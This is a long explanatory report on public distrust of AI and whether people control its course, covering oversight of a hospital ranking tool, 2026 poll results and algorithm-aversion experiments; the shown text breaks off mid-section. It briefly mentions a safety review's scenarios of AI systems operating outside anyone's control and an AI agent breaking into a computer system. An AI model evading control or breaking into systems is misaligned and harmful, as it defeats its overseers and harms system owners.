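# Skepticism about AI and whether people control the course of technology

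## What the doubt is about and what the reassurance claims

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to machine-based systems that perform tasks that normally take human intelligence, such as writing a letter or spotting a tumor on a scan. Many people distrust AI, for different reasons. Some doubt that the systems work as well as the sellers claim. Others accept that the systems work but doubt that the benefits will reach anyone besides the owners. Some also question whether anyone is in a position to decide the overall direction of AI development.

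The standard reply to doubts about whether people can steer technology is that people design it, buy it and can stop using it, so its course remains theirs to decide. This report calls that reply the assurance. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped to produce, concludes that the trajectory of general-purpose AI "is not fixed" and that the choices of developers, governments, institutions and communities will shape it. That claim is similar to the assurance but weaker, because choices can shape an outcome that nobody chose. The review also examines scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control.

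### Applications, frontier models and agents

In everyday speech "AI" covers things that differ a good deal in who has a say over them.

An AI application is a use of AI for a particular job, such as screening loan requests at a bank or ranking a hospital's waiting patients by urgency. Somebody has picked the job in advance and bought or built the software to do it.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and "general-purpose" means that it can handle many kinds of task. Most people use such models through a chat assistant. In Bengio and colleagues' terms, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other parts. A model stops being a frontier model when better ones appear. Few organizations can develop one, because building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions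 of dollars. A hospital that buys an application with a frontier model inside may adjust the application's settings, but it had no part in training the model.

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, with little human direction between them. Manus, a popular agent, can search the web, write software and make purchases online. Someone might ask such an agent to order a replacement for a broken dishwasher part. The agent would look up the part, compare shops and place the order, and the person would decide few of these steps.

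One product can be several of these things at once. If a hospital used an agent to rank patients and order their tests, that product would be both an application and an agent, quite possibly built on a frontier model. The distinctions still matter for following the arguments. A nurse who objects to a ranking tool and a computer scientist who fears the next frontier model will both say that they distrust AI, but evidence that resolves the nurse's complaint may not address the computer scientist's fear.

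### Who controls a hospital's ranking tool

A hypothetical but realistic example is an emergency department that uses an AI application to rank its waiting patients. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* that American hospitals have been adding AI to their electronic record systems, mainly to predict how patients' health will develop and what risks they face.

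At least three parties might claim some control over the tool. A patient can refuse it (individual control), the hospital can switch it off (institutional control), and a society can decide whether tools of this sort replace nurses (collective control). These kinds of control differ in more than scale, and one can easily exist without the others.

Patients may generally refuse a treatment for any reason, including distrust of AI, but refusing to be ranked by an AI tool is harder. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement*, an analysis that deals with Britain's National Health Service, points out that medical professionals decide how to process samples and which tests to run. It is therefore unclear whether the right to refuse treatment extends to refusing an AI analysis of one's tissue slides. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, a legal study from 2024,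 found no explicit patient's right in European Union or Council of Europe law to avoid automated medical decisions. It also found no clear duty on doctors to disclose every use of AI, and patients can hardly refuse a tool they don't know about. Even a patient who opts out of the ranking still needs a place in a queue that the tool has ordered for everyone else.

If a hospital honors a patient's refusal of AI, someone must assess the patient by hand, so the refusal means little unless such a person is on duty. *Preventive governance for patient-centred medical AI* says that a right to refuse has meaning only where a clinically reasonable alternative exists. One respondent in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, a pilot survey, wondered what would happen to the right once AI reading of scans became normal and the people who could read them unaided had lost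 the skill or left. One person's worry doesn't show how likely this is, but the right does depend on keeping people with that skill. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, which concerns large language models (AI models that work with text), treats a patient's demand that a hospital keep parallel staff or systems as one of the less compelling claims, to be weighed against safety, fairness and cost. If that is right, the hospital's staffing decisions determine how much the right to refuse is worth to the patient.

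The hospital seems better placed because it bought the tool and has the formal right to switch it off. Whether it can do so in practice depends on whether it has effective control, which is the ability to understand what a system does and change it in time.

Research on human oversight has worked out what such an ability takes. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask when a person who supervises an AI system can reliably reduce its risks, and they propose four conditions:

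- **Causal power.** Some action open to the person would change the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access.** The person knows enough about the situation to see the risk and to pick an action that averts it.
- **Self-control.** The person can decide on that action and carry it through, which includes staying attentive through a dull shift.
- **Fitting intentions.** The person wants to reduce the risk.

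A stop button that does not work fails the test of causal power, as does a supervisor's intervention that everyone in the workplace routinely ignores. Sterz and colleagues call these "pseudo-options".

A nurse whose override button works has causal power over the ranking tool. But if the screen shows her only the order of the patients, not the reasons for it, and thirty people are waiting, she may not learn that the tool ranked a man too low until he collapses. She had the formal right to intervene all along, but she lacked effective control because she understood the problem too late. Effective control does not require good intentions. A manager who understands the tool and could correct it this afternoon, but would rather save the money, has effective control and is using it badly.

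There are also more mundane obstacles to intervening. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists the effort, time and money that an intervention takes, and the need for coordination when several people share the oversight. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) adds that workers need competence and some encouragement to intervene, as well as permission. Wells and Park (2026), in *AI Comes for Nursing*, a publication of the AI Now Institute, describe a nurse who spends a week looking for anyone on staff able to override the AI system that assigns her shifts. The nurse is a fictional composite based on real nurses' experiences, so her story doesn't show how common the problem is. It does illustrate how a hospital could presumably be able to cancel its scheduling software next year while nobody the nurse can reach is able to change her shift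 tonight.

Neither the patient's refusal nor the hospital's off switch settles whether ranking tools take over nurses' work in general. If one hospital goes back to ranking by hand, the hospital across town can keep cutting staff. If a society decides the general question at all, it does so through means such as staffing laws, public insurance rules and bargaining between unions and employers. Bengio and colleagues call the underlying capacity "collective autonomy", which they define as a group's effective capacity to form and act on shared beliefs, values and goals, with meaningful options and without undue outside influence.

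Union contracts are a small, local example of people trying to control how AI is used. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026) reports that nurses at Allegheny General Hospital won protections concerning AI in a new contract. Thubron's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* recounts that nurses at several New York hospitals struck for 41 days early in 2026 and won a three-year contract that included safeguards against AI. That summer one of the hospitals, Montefiore in the Bronx, laid off the 12 nurses who had been documenting for insurers that patients' care was necessary. The union blamed Datavant's paperwork software and called the layoffs a breach of the contract. Truthdig's *New York City Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Them* (2026) reports that Montefiore denied replacing anyone with the software. If the union is right,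 the nurses had won safeguards collectively but could not enforce them in time. If the hospital is right, the layoffs had some other cause and the safeguards did not apply. The software had nothing to do with ranking patients, and the episode is evidence about contracts more than about clinical AI.

Collective control would not necessarily favor the nurses, either. Mills Rodrigo notes that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, and Mehmet Oz, who runs the federal Medicare and Medicaid programs, have promoted AI nurses for areas short of staff. The public would exercise as much control by voting for AI nurses as by forbidding them. Control by lawmakers also does not automatically give control to individual nurses and patients. A parliament could forbid hospitals to replace nurses with ranking tools, and a nurse could still work beside a tool she cannot correct, caring for a patient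 who does not know it is being used.

The ranking tool is "in human hands" if a vendor's engineers and a hospital's finance director decide everything about it, but also if patients, nurses and voters have a real say. Most people in the waiting room would find only the second arrangement reassuring.

Experts raised the same point in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Elon University and the Pew Research Center asked technology experts and other engaged internet users whether, by 2035, AI-based systems would let people easily control most of the technology-aided decisions relevant to their lives. Elon University's *Anonymous Responses* (2023) reports that 56 percent said no. The figure is old and does not describe public opinion, but the respondents' reasons are less dated. Respondents often said that the powerful interests behind the main digital tools have little incentive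 to give users more control. One compared the future to a hospital visit, where patients "remain in control" but choose among options that doctors generate using knowledge the patients lack, and that are limited to what society has agreed to make affordable.

### The assurance as an argument

The assurance usually arrives as a single sentence. Written out, it needs four premises:

1. Every step in making and using a technology is a human decision.
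2. Those who decide could decide otherwise.
3. Enough of them can act together to change the result.
4. The technology makes no decisions of its own that affect its course.

Therefore, the technology's course stays in human hands.

The premise about human decisions is best read as a claim about the decisions to train, release and use a system. It would be false if it meant that a person chose every rule inside the system. People choose the data for the ranking tool, set up its training, test it, install it and update it, but nobody writes the rule that puts chest pain ahead of a broken wrist. Present-day AI models learn such patterns from examples, as an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside them.

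"Could decide otherwise" also has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, the hospital's board could decide otherwise as long as no one forces it to buy the tool. On the strong reading, the board must also know what it is declining, and the hospital must be able to survive the consequences of declining. The conclusion needs something close to the strong reading. Otherwise the reassurance establishes only that people have formal rights over technology, which few skeptics deny.

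The premise about acting together is needed because people can each choose freely and still produce a result that nobody chose. Every driver in a traffic jam decided to drive and could have stayed at home, but nobody decided to create the jam. Similarly, if hospitals, patients and voters each chose freely but no large group of them could act together, people would make every decision about ranking tools without anyone deciding the overall course.

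The premise is that technology does not decide its own course. In a loose sense, the ranking tool makes a decision whenever it puts one patient ahead of another. This is consistent with the premise, because people still decide whether to renew the tool's license, retrain the model or extend it to other wards. The premise is obvious for a hammer, but it needs an argument for AI agents, which choose many of their own steps and can write software.

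Even if all four premises are true, the argument does not show that the public shares control, because "enough of them" might be a dozen executives.

Skeptics of AI divide over the reassurance that people control the course of technology. Some accept it because they blame companies rather than machines, and think other people in charge would have made better decisions. Others reject it because they think nobody can stop AI's development any longer.

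In *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026), the historian G. Pascal Zachary observes that academic specialists mostly see technology as something societies shape, while virtually every influential American who speaks about AI presents it as at some level out of control. His main example is Senator Bernie Sanders, whom he places close to technological determinism, roughly the view that technology follows its own logic and society has to adapt. Sanders is harder to classify than that, because he wants AI to serve human needs instead of enriching a few billionaires, and he proposes a 32-hour work week without loss of pay and much higher taxes on the wealthy. Those would be odd proposals from someone who thought people were powerless. But they concern who gains and who loses once the technology has arrived, and a person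 can believe that the public can still decide that while doubting that it has much say in what the companies build.

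## What surveys show about public doubt

Pew Research Center (2026), a nonpartisan polling organization, has asked American adults every year since 2021, in much the same words, whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. Between 2021 and June 2026, the share who were more concerned rose from 37 to 52 percent, and the share who were more excited fell from 18 to 9 percent.

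| Year | More concerned (all adults, %) | Equally concerned and excited (%) | More excited (%) | More concerned, Republicans (%) | More concerned, Democrats (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 | 45 | 31 |
| 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 | 45 | 31 |
| 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 | 59 | 46 |
| 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 | 55 | 46 |
| 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 | 50 | 51 |
| 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 | 49 | 56 |

Almost all of the increase in Americans' concern about AI came between 2022 and 2023. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 is an obvious possible cause, though the survey data alone can't show what changed people's minds. Since then concern has stayed between 50 and 52 percent, and differences that small could easily be sampling noise.

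Overall concern about AI has stayed flat since 2023, but the parties have switched places. Republicans used to be more worried than Democrats by 13 or 14 points, and by 2026 Democrats were more worried by 7. Most of the change came from the ideological ends of the parties. Over three years, concern rose from 45 to 63 percent among liberal Democrats and fell 14 points among conservative Republicans, while it did not change significantly among moderates in either party. People seem to be taking cues from politicians, since the Trump administration has pushed for rapid AI development, but Pew's figures don't rule out other explanations.

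Park (2026) reports in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that concern has also kept rising among young adults. In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 65 percent of adults under 30 said AI is bad for society, compared with 53 percent of those 40 and older (ABC News, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026). This is the reverse of the age gap one might expect with a new technology.

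### What worries people

The ABC poll also gave people a list of possible harms and asked how likely each was. The largest share, 73 percent, saw a high risk that AI will break into secure computer systems. Some 65 percent saw a high risk that it will eliminate many jobs, 62 percent that people will lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI, and 54 percent that economic inequality will grow. A third saw a high risk of human extinction. Expectations of benefits were lower, with 34 percent seeing a big chance that AI will make everyday tasks easier and 13 percent that it will create many new jobs.

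Worry about job loss shows the clearest upward trend. In 2024, 64 percent of Americans told Pew Research Center that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. Two years later, 71 percent said so, and Democrats accounted for nearly all of the increase.

Other people doubt that the systems work. Pew Research Center's *How Americans followed the 2026 midterm results* (2026) mentions a February survey in which 76 percent of adults who don't use AI chatbots said a lack of trust in the chatbots' accuracy was at least a minor reason. People who know AI well have similar concerns. In 2024, 70 percent of the AI experts Pew surveyed were extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, slightly more than the 66 percent of the general public.

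People's doubts about AI also depend on the job it would do. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, found that 60 percent of adults were uncomfortable with AI in tasks like diagnosis and treatment, twice the share who were comfortable. Yet many were open to AI doing particular jobs, above all translating for patients, as long as a human reviewed its work. They were least open to AI deciding insurance claims, a difference that a single figure for "distrust of AI in medicine" would hide.

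Concern about control is also widespread. In a September 2026 poll by AP-NORC, a partnership of the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, 64 percent of adults said AI is developing too quickly in the US (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 8 percent said too slowly, and about a quarter said the pace was about right. Among Democrats, 76 percent said too quickly, compared with 54 percent of Republicans.

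About 8 in 10 also called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with little difference between the parties, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Only about half gave the same importance to promoting technological innovation, which suggests that respondents weren't agreeing to everything that sounded nice, even though human control is hard to oppose. A bigger problem is that someone who wants nurses to have control would give the same answer as someone who wants Congress to have it.

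Data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI, are even less popular. In the ABC report, 66 percent of respondents opposed building new ones in the US, and 72 percent opposed building one in their own community. Majorities of Democrats (81 percent), independents (76 percent) and Republicans (58 percent) opposed a local one.

Those numbers reflect environmental concerns more than distrust of AI. In Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), survey researchers report asking 1,000 adults in August to explain their opposition in their own words. Environmental harm came up in 28 percent of answers, and broad distrust of AI or its industry in 13 percent. A September poll by The New York Times and Siena University had similar results. TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026)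 reports that 32 percent named water or the environment as their biggest worry and 18 percent a general distrust or dislike of AI. Many of these people would presumably also oppose a warehouse that did the same environmental damage. Local opposition matters politically whatever its motive, but it is a poor measure of how many people distrust AI itself.

### How wording changes the answer

Writing for the research website Our World in Data, Roser (2026) compares five recent American surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. All five found more negative than positive views of AI, but the gap ranged from modest to very large.

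Much of the difference between polls depends on whether people can choose a middle answer. Pew offers one, and 37 percent chose it in 2026, while 52 percent were negative and 9 percent positive, a ratio of nearly six to one. In the ABC poll, where almost everyone picked a side, 57 percent called AI bad for society and 42 percent called it good. When Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, 55 percent said harm and 34 percent said good.

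A middle option draws answers from both ends, but apparently more from the positive end. The negative share in Pew's survey is 5 points below ABC's, while the positive share is 33 points below. The comparison is imperfect because being concerned about AI isn't the same as judging it bad for society. Still, a reasonable guess is that most Americans who call AI good when they have to choose have mixed feelings about it, and few are enthusiastic. The headlines "Six times as many Americans are worried as excited" and "Four in ten Americans say AI is good for society" would both be accurate but would leave very different impressions.

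Gallup found mixed feelings about AI while preparing a worldwide survey. *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* (Lau and Nugroho, 2026) describes test interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. The interviewers asked whether AI made people more hopeful or more worried about the future, and many refused to choose. One Indian participant was "70% hopeful and 30% worried." Gallup replaced the question with separate ones about each feeling, so people can say yes to both happiness and worry.

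People in the same interviews mostly took "AI" to mean chatbots, and they often left out things like search tools and predictive business systems. This problem affects every poll on the subject. A woman who tells a pollster that AI worries her may never have considered the software that determines how long she waits in an emergency department.

Answers to questions about extinction are especially sensitive to wording. In September 2026 Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival." Thirty-eight percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned. Roser adds these to conclude that 73 percent believe there is such a risk. That is fair if "a risk" includes small ones, since someone who puts the chance at one in a hundred could sensibly be very concerned. But it doesn't mean that 73 percent think a catastrophe is likely.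 When the ABC poll asked about a high risk of extinction, 33 percent saw one.

Undecided respondents also complicate polls on data centers. A Reuters/Ipsos poll from June found 57 percent opposed to a data center in their community and 14 percent okay with one, leaving nearly three in ten in neither camp (Reuters, 2026). The higher opposition in ABC's October poll, 72 percent, may reflect hardening opinion, but it may also come from how the two polls handled the undecided. CBS News' *More favor than oppose data centers in their area* (2026), whose headline has the result backwards, reports that opponents outnumbered supporters by more than two to one, that many people weren't sure, and that only 16 percent felt they knew a lot about data centers.

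Roser notes that Pew's 2021 question included a short definition and used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs" instead of "artificial intelligence (AI)." The answer options were the same, and Pew treats the results as one trend, but some of the difference between 2021 and 2026 could come from the change in wording.

### Who answered the questions

In a probability sample, the pollster selects people at random from the whole population. Pew, for example, mails invitations to random addresses from the Postal Service's files and asks the adult with the next birthday in each household to join its panel. In an opt-in panel, people sign themselves up. Pollsters can weight either kind of sample, counting some answers more heavily so that the mix of ages, sexes, education levels and so on matches the population's. Weighting can't correct for a difference that nobody has measured,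 such as if people who volunteer for online surveys like the internet more than others do.

Opt-in polls can give very different results from surveys of probability panels. Roser cites an opt-in poll in which 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to its probability panel, 3 percent agreed. Roser left opt-in polls out of his comparison for this reason.

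| Survey | When (2026) | Adults | How the pollster found them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | March | 1,397 | Random phone numbers |
| Gallup and Bentley University | May | 3,270 | Probability panel |
| Pew | June | 3,488 | Probability panel |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July | 1,320 | Probability panel |
| CBS/YouGov | September | 2,051 | Opt-in panel |
| AP-NORC | September | 2,140 | Probability panel |
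| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos | October | 2,545 | Probability panel |

CBS describes its sample as nationally representative, by which it means that the responses were weighted, but YouGov generally recruits people who sign up for its panel. Opt-in polls can still be useful, even though one produced an extreme result about the Holocaust. The CBS poll's main finding, that Americans want AI to slow down, matches the AP-NORC poll taken a week later from a random sample. Its findings deserve more caution where no probability survey supports them.

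Random selection also has limits, because people can ignore the invitation. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), which covers a November survey on the same panel, gives a response rate of 89 percent among panel members. The rate falls to 3 percent when Pew counts everyone who ignored the original invitation or later dropped out. Pew would understate doubt about AI if people who distrust it are less likely to join a survey panel, and overstate it if worried people are more eager to be heard. A poll's margin of error doesn't account for either possibility, because it measures only chance variation in who is selected.

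I would therefore put little weight on a difference of three or four points between two polls.

 Nobody should make much of a gap of one or two points between parties or years either.

### The United States and other countries

Americans are unusually pessimistic about AI. Diego-Rosell's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (2026) presents a Gallup study of 37 countries in which optimism outweighed concern overall, though worry was high in Western countries. Gallup ran the study with Microsoft, which sells AI products. Cave's *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds* reports that on average 72 percent of respondents felt curious, happy or excited about AI, and 41 percent felt worried, sad or angry. Positive feelings led in 34 of the 37 countries. The exceptions were the United States, Egypt and Palestine, according to Punto Informatico's *Gli americani hanno paura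 dell'AI, ma la usano*, an Italian report on the study.

Among people who had heard of AI, 74 percent of Americans said they were worried, the highest share in any country surveyed, followed by 67 percent of the Dutch and 64 percent of Canadians. Only 36 percent of Americans thought AI would help their country, compared with 93 percent of people in China.

The optimism comes in large part from counting curiosity as a positive feeling, though people can be curious about something they dread. In the median country, 64 percent were curious about AI, but only 39 percent were happy about it and 34 percent were excited.

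Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) reports that in 34 of 37 countries, a different set from Gallup's, people were more likely to expect AI to reduce jobs than to add them. Pew's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026) reports that a median of just 14 percent in high-income countries and 13 percent in middle-income ones were more excited than concerned. Concern was more common in the high-income countries, at 40 percent compared with 31 percent. Pew's results are less cheerful than Gallup's but compatible with them, because a person can be curious about AI, expect it to destroy jobs and feel no particular excitement.

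Unfamiliarity with AI may explain some of the calm in poorer countries. In the middle-income countries Pew surveyed, a median of 28 percent had heard nothing about AI, compared with 9 percent in the high-income ones, and more people were unsure what it would do to jobs. But unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, since China, Singapore and Israel are all fairly positive about AI and have a higher proportion of daily users than the US.

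Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* draws on Ipsos surveys in 30 countries and finds that in many of them, the share of people who think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks grew between 2022 and 2025. This suggests that AI's growing abilities do not automatically produce distrust.

### Worried users

Gallup's American figures give only weak support to the idea that people fear AI because they haven't tried it. Worry was lowest among daily users, at 68 percent, and highest among people who used AI but not daily, at 80 percent. Among people who had never used it, 74 percent were worried.

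Trust in AI's answers differs much more between users and non-users. About 45 percent of American daily users trusted AI's accuracy, compared with 8 percent of those who had never tried it. Using AI may build trust, or people who already trust it may use it more. Gallup says it can't tell which, according to Punto Informatico.

Someone can use AI every day and worry about it without being inconsistent, so daily use is weak evidence that a person approves of where AI is heading. In the ABC poll, 50 percent said AI was good for them personally, but only 42 percent thought it was good for society. An accountant might save an hour a day with AI and still fear that it will leave her firm with no reason to hire trainees.

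### Slowing down and what it would cost

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans want to slow AI development and very few want to stop it completely. Most also think the US must develop AI faster than China. If slowing down meant that China took the lead, some respondents would have to choose between these goals, and the poll doesn't show which they would choose.

It is uncertain how strongly people want to beat China. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half of adults called competing with China a highly important goal for AI policy. People can more easily agree that the country needs to stay ahead than rank that goal among others, and the two polls also drew their samples differently.

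Support for restrictions is broad but perhaps not very strong. Two-thirds of adults in the ABC poll said the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI. In the Times/Siena poll of likely voters, 56 percent favored limits on AI data centers and 38 percent favored a total ban, yet most voters cared more about other issues. Respondents can say yes to slower development without giving anything up, so a better test would be to ask whether they would still say yes if it meant, for example, a later cure for a disease or a worse assistant at work.

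Polls with fixed answer options reveal little about why people answer as they do. Someone who says AI is moving too fast may fear for her job, dislike AI companies, or have just read about an AI agent that broke into a computer system. Experiments can separate such reasons better than polls.

The polls also leave open whether people believe the control they ask for is possible. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who took part in the AP-NORC poll, told the Associated Press that he could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate around the clock. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said. About 4 in 10 adults in the same poll trusted neither party to handle AI.

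## Why people distrust particular uses of AI

To find out why people distrust AI, a researcher can give two groups the same advice, tell one group it came from a person and the other it came from an algorithm, and see which group follows it more closely. If the researcher assigns the labels at random, a large difference between the groups must come from the label.

Much of this research is about algorithm aversion, which means preferring a human's judgment to an algorithm's even when you know the algorithm is more accurate. The best-known experiments date from 2015 to 2019, before ChatGPT, and most used simple algorithms, such as a statistical formula with eight inputs or an average of other people's guesses.

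### Seeing the machine make a mistake

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people in a university laboratory to act as a business school's admissions officer. They read eight facts about each real applicant, such as test scores and essay quality, and forecast how well the applicant had done compared with classmates. A statistical model also forecast each applicant's performance from the same facts.

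One group of participants made 15 practice forecasts and learned the size of their errors. A second group watched the model make 15 forecasts and learned the size of its errors, a third did both, and a fourth skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

People who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to bet on it, even though the humans' forecasts had 15 to 29 percent more error. The researchers got the same result when they asked 410 people online, and then another 1,036, to rank American states by number of airline passengers, a task in which the humans' error was almost twice the model's. Across all five studies, 83 percent of the people who saw both sets of practice forecasts saw the model do better, yet they were among the least likely to choose it.

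Watching the model perform made people much less confident in its accuracy. In the first study, people who did not do the practice guessed that the model would come within 5 percentiles of the truth 47 percent of the time, while people who had watched only the model guessed 28 percent. The effect on bets was sometimes smaller. In the largest study, among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast, 63 percent bet on it if they hadn't seen it perform and 55 percent if they had.

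Some loss of confidence was reasonable, because people expected far too much at first. Participants with no practice expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6. They expected to get 17 right themselves, but people got about 2. Seeing the model's small errors reliably lowered people's confidence in it, while their own larger errors did not reliably lower their confidence in themselves, which looks like a bias.

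Dietvorst and colleagues tested only two forecasting tasks, and they point out that a large enough advantage would presumably win people back. Later experiments support that. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, a 2022 study that also used statistical predictions, found that the aversion disappeared as the error people saw from the AI got smaller. People in these experiments apparently judged a machine's mistakes too harshly, but they still took the size of the mistakes into account.

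### When people prefer the algorithm

Before they see any mistakes, people often trust an algorithm more than a person. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave them all the same advice, 163 pounds, and let them guess again. The advice was one pound off. Half read that it was the average guess of earlier participants, and half read that an algorithm had calculated it from those guesses.

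The researchers measured how far each person moved toward the advice, from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for adopting it. If the advice was 163 pounds, someone who changed a guess from 143 pounds to 152 would have moved 9 of the 20 pounds toward it, a score of 0.45. The average score was 0.45 when the advice was attributed to an algorithm and 0.30 when the same advice was attributed to people.

The label had a similar effect when people forecast the chart positions of songs and how attractive a stranger would find a possible date. The researchers also asked 119 academics, recruited through a mailing list for scholars of decision-making and through personal requests, to predict the result of the dating experiment. On average, the academics predicted that people would give more weight to the human advice, so even specialists had come to expect algorithm aversion.

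These results are compatible with the earlier ones because nobody in Logg and colleagues' experiments saw the algorithm fail. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants were also fairly willing to use the model before they had seen it perform.

People's willingness to rely on an algorithm also depends on the alternative. When Logg and colleagues let 403 people choose whose estimate would determine their bonus, 88 percent preferred the algorithm's to another participant's, but only 66 percent preferred it to their own. Some apparent distrust of machines may therefore be confidence in one's own judgment. That would help explain why 70 American national security professionals, also studied by Logg and colleagues, gave little weight to advice from either an algorithm or other people. They made worse forecasts than members of the public who had the algorithm's advice.

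The word "appreciation" may overstate how much people trust algorithms. In a further experiment, participants learned that the algorithm's advice combined the estimates of 314 people. They trusted it more than they trusted a random stranger, but on average they moved their own estimates only about a third of the way toward its advice, when they would have done best to adopt it completely.

### Opacity, feeling and the individual case

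Visible mistakes are one reason people distrust AI. De Freitas and colleagues (2023) group the others into five categories: people resist AI because it seems opaque, unfeeling, rigid or too autonomous, or simply because it isn't human.

Some people object to AI's opacity because nobody can see how the system reached its answer. *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) traces resistance to medical AI partly to the feeling that algorithms are hard to understand and partly to people's illusion that they understand how doctors decide. For example, a woman who has never asked her dermatologist how to tell a harmless mole from a cancer may still feel that she knows roughly how it works. Opacity could still be a good objection to an algorithm, because the dermatologist can at least answer her questions.

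The belief that machines lack feeling matters most for tasks that seem to need it. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann ran six experiments on this with more than 56,000 participants, most of them people who saw advertisements on Facebook. In one, described in their *Let the Machine Decide* (2019), the ads offered dating or financial advice from either a person or an algorithm. For dating advice, 2.1 percent clicked on the ad with the human adviser and 0.5 percent on the ad with the algorithm. For financial advice, the figures were 1.8 and 1.6 percent.

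Clicking takes little effort and shows interest more than trust. Still, a general dislike of algorithms doesn't easily explain why the difference was fourfold for dating and almost nonexistent for finance. Logg and colleagues found that people gave more weight to an algorithm's advice about romantic attraction, but their participants were guessing what number a stranger would give, which has a right answer, while the Facebook users were looking at an offer of help with their own love lives. *When Consumers Trust AI Recommendations or Resist Them*, a 2020 American Marketing Association release, describes a related divide. In data from more than 3,000 people, trust in AI recommendations depended on whether people cared about a product's practical qualities or the pleasure of using it.

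People's ideas about which tasks suit a machine are easy to change. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020), a summary of the same research, reports that more people clicked on an ad for algorithmic dating advice when the ad claimed that quantifiable data is the best way to choose whom to date. In another experiment, Castelo and colleagues asked people to rely on an algorithm to predict a stock index. Reliance was 0.22 when they described stock prices as driven by feelings and 0.41 when they described them as driven by numbers. The gap nearly vanished, to 0.36 and 0.40, among people who had first read that algorithms can create art and understand emotions. In both experiments the researchers raised trust without improving the algorithm, so rising trust doesn't necessarily mean that an algorithm has improved.

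Some people distrust AI because they see it as rigid and fear it will treat everyone alike. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) use the term "uniqueness neglect" for patients' worry that an AI provider will overlook what is unique about them. In experiments with real and hypothetical choices, people were less likely to use care from an automated provider than from a human one, and they would pay less for it.

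Several results suggest that people resist automated diagnosis because they think it is fine for the average patient but see themselves as different. The resistance was stronger in people who considered themselves more unusual. It disappeared when Longoni and colleagues described the AI's care as personalized, and also when the care was for someone else.

Critics who reanalyzed the data found that people clearly preferred the AI when they knew that it performed better than the human. In a 2020 reply, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge said they had never claimed that people always reject medical AI. In their view, resistance counts against the AI as a higher price would, and good performance can outweigh it. That makes the finding less dramatic but more believable. The experiments also don't show whether AI actually overlooks what is particular to a patient, and a patient whose condition was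 rare in the training data might be right to worry that it does.

Resistance also disappeared when the AI only supported a human provider's decision, which fits the poll finding that many Americans are open to AI in medicine if a human reviews its work. A separate problem is whether the human really checks the AI's advice or just approves it.

People are partly right that models are rigid. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments thought humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. The model was a fixed formula, so it couldn't learn from its errors unless somebody rebuilt it.

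These experiments give less support to the idea that people reject machines just for not being human. If they did, Logg and colleagues' participants should have given more weight to the human advice, but they gave more to the machine's. A preference for humans could still matter in work where human company is part of the service, such as sitting with a dying patient, but forecasting experiments can't measure that.

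### How much control people ask for

Autonomy, De Freitas and colleagues' remaining heading, bears directly on the assurance that people stay in charge of technology. If people resist a tool because it leaves them no control, giving them some should reduce the resistance. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested how much control people need.

In a laboratory experiment, 288 people forecasted high school students' percentiles on a math test and could choose to use a statistical model. They all learned in advance that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32 percent of those who had to accept its forecasts unchanged chose the model, compared with 76 percent of those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

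A second experiment, with 816 people online, varied the size of the permitted adjustment.

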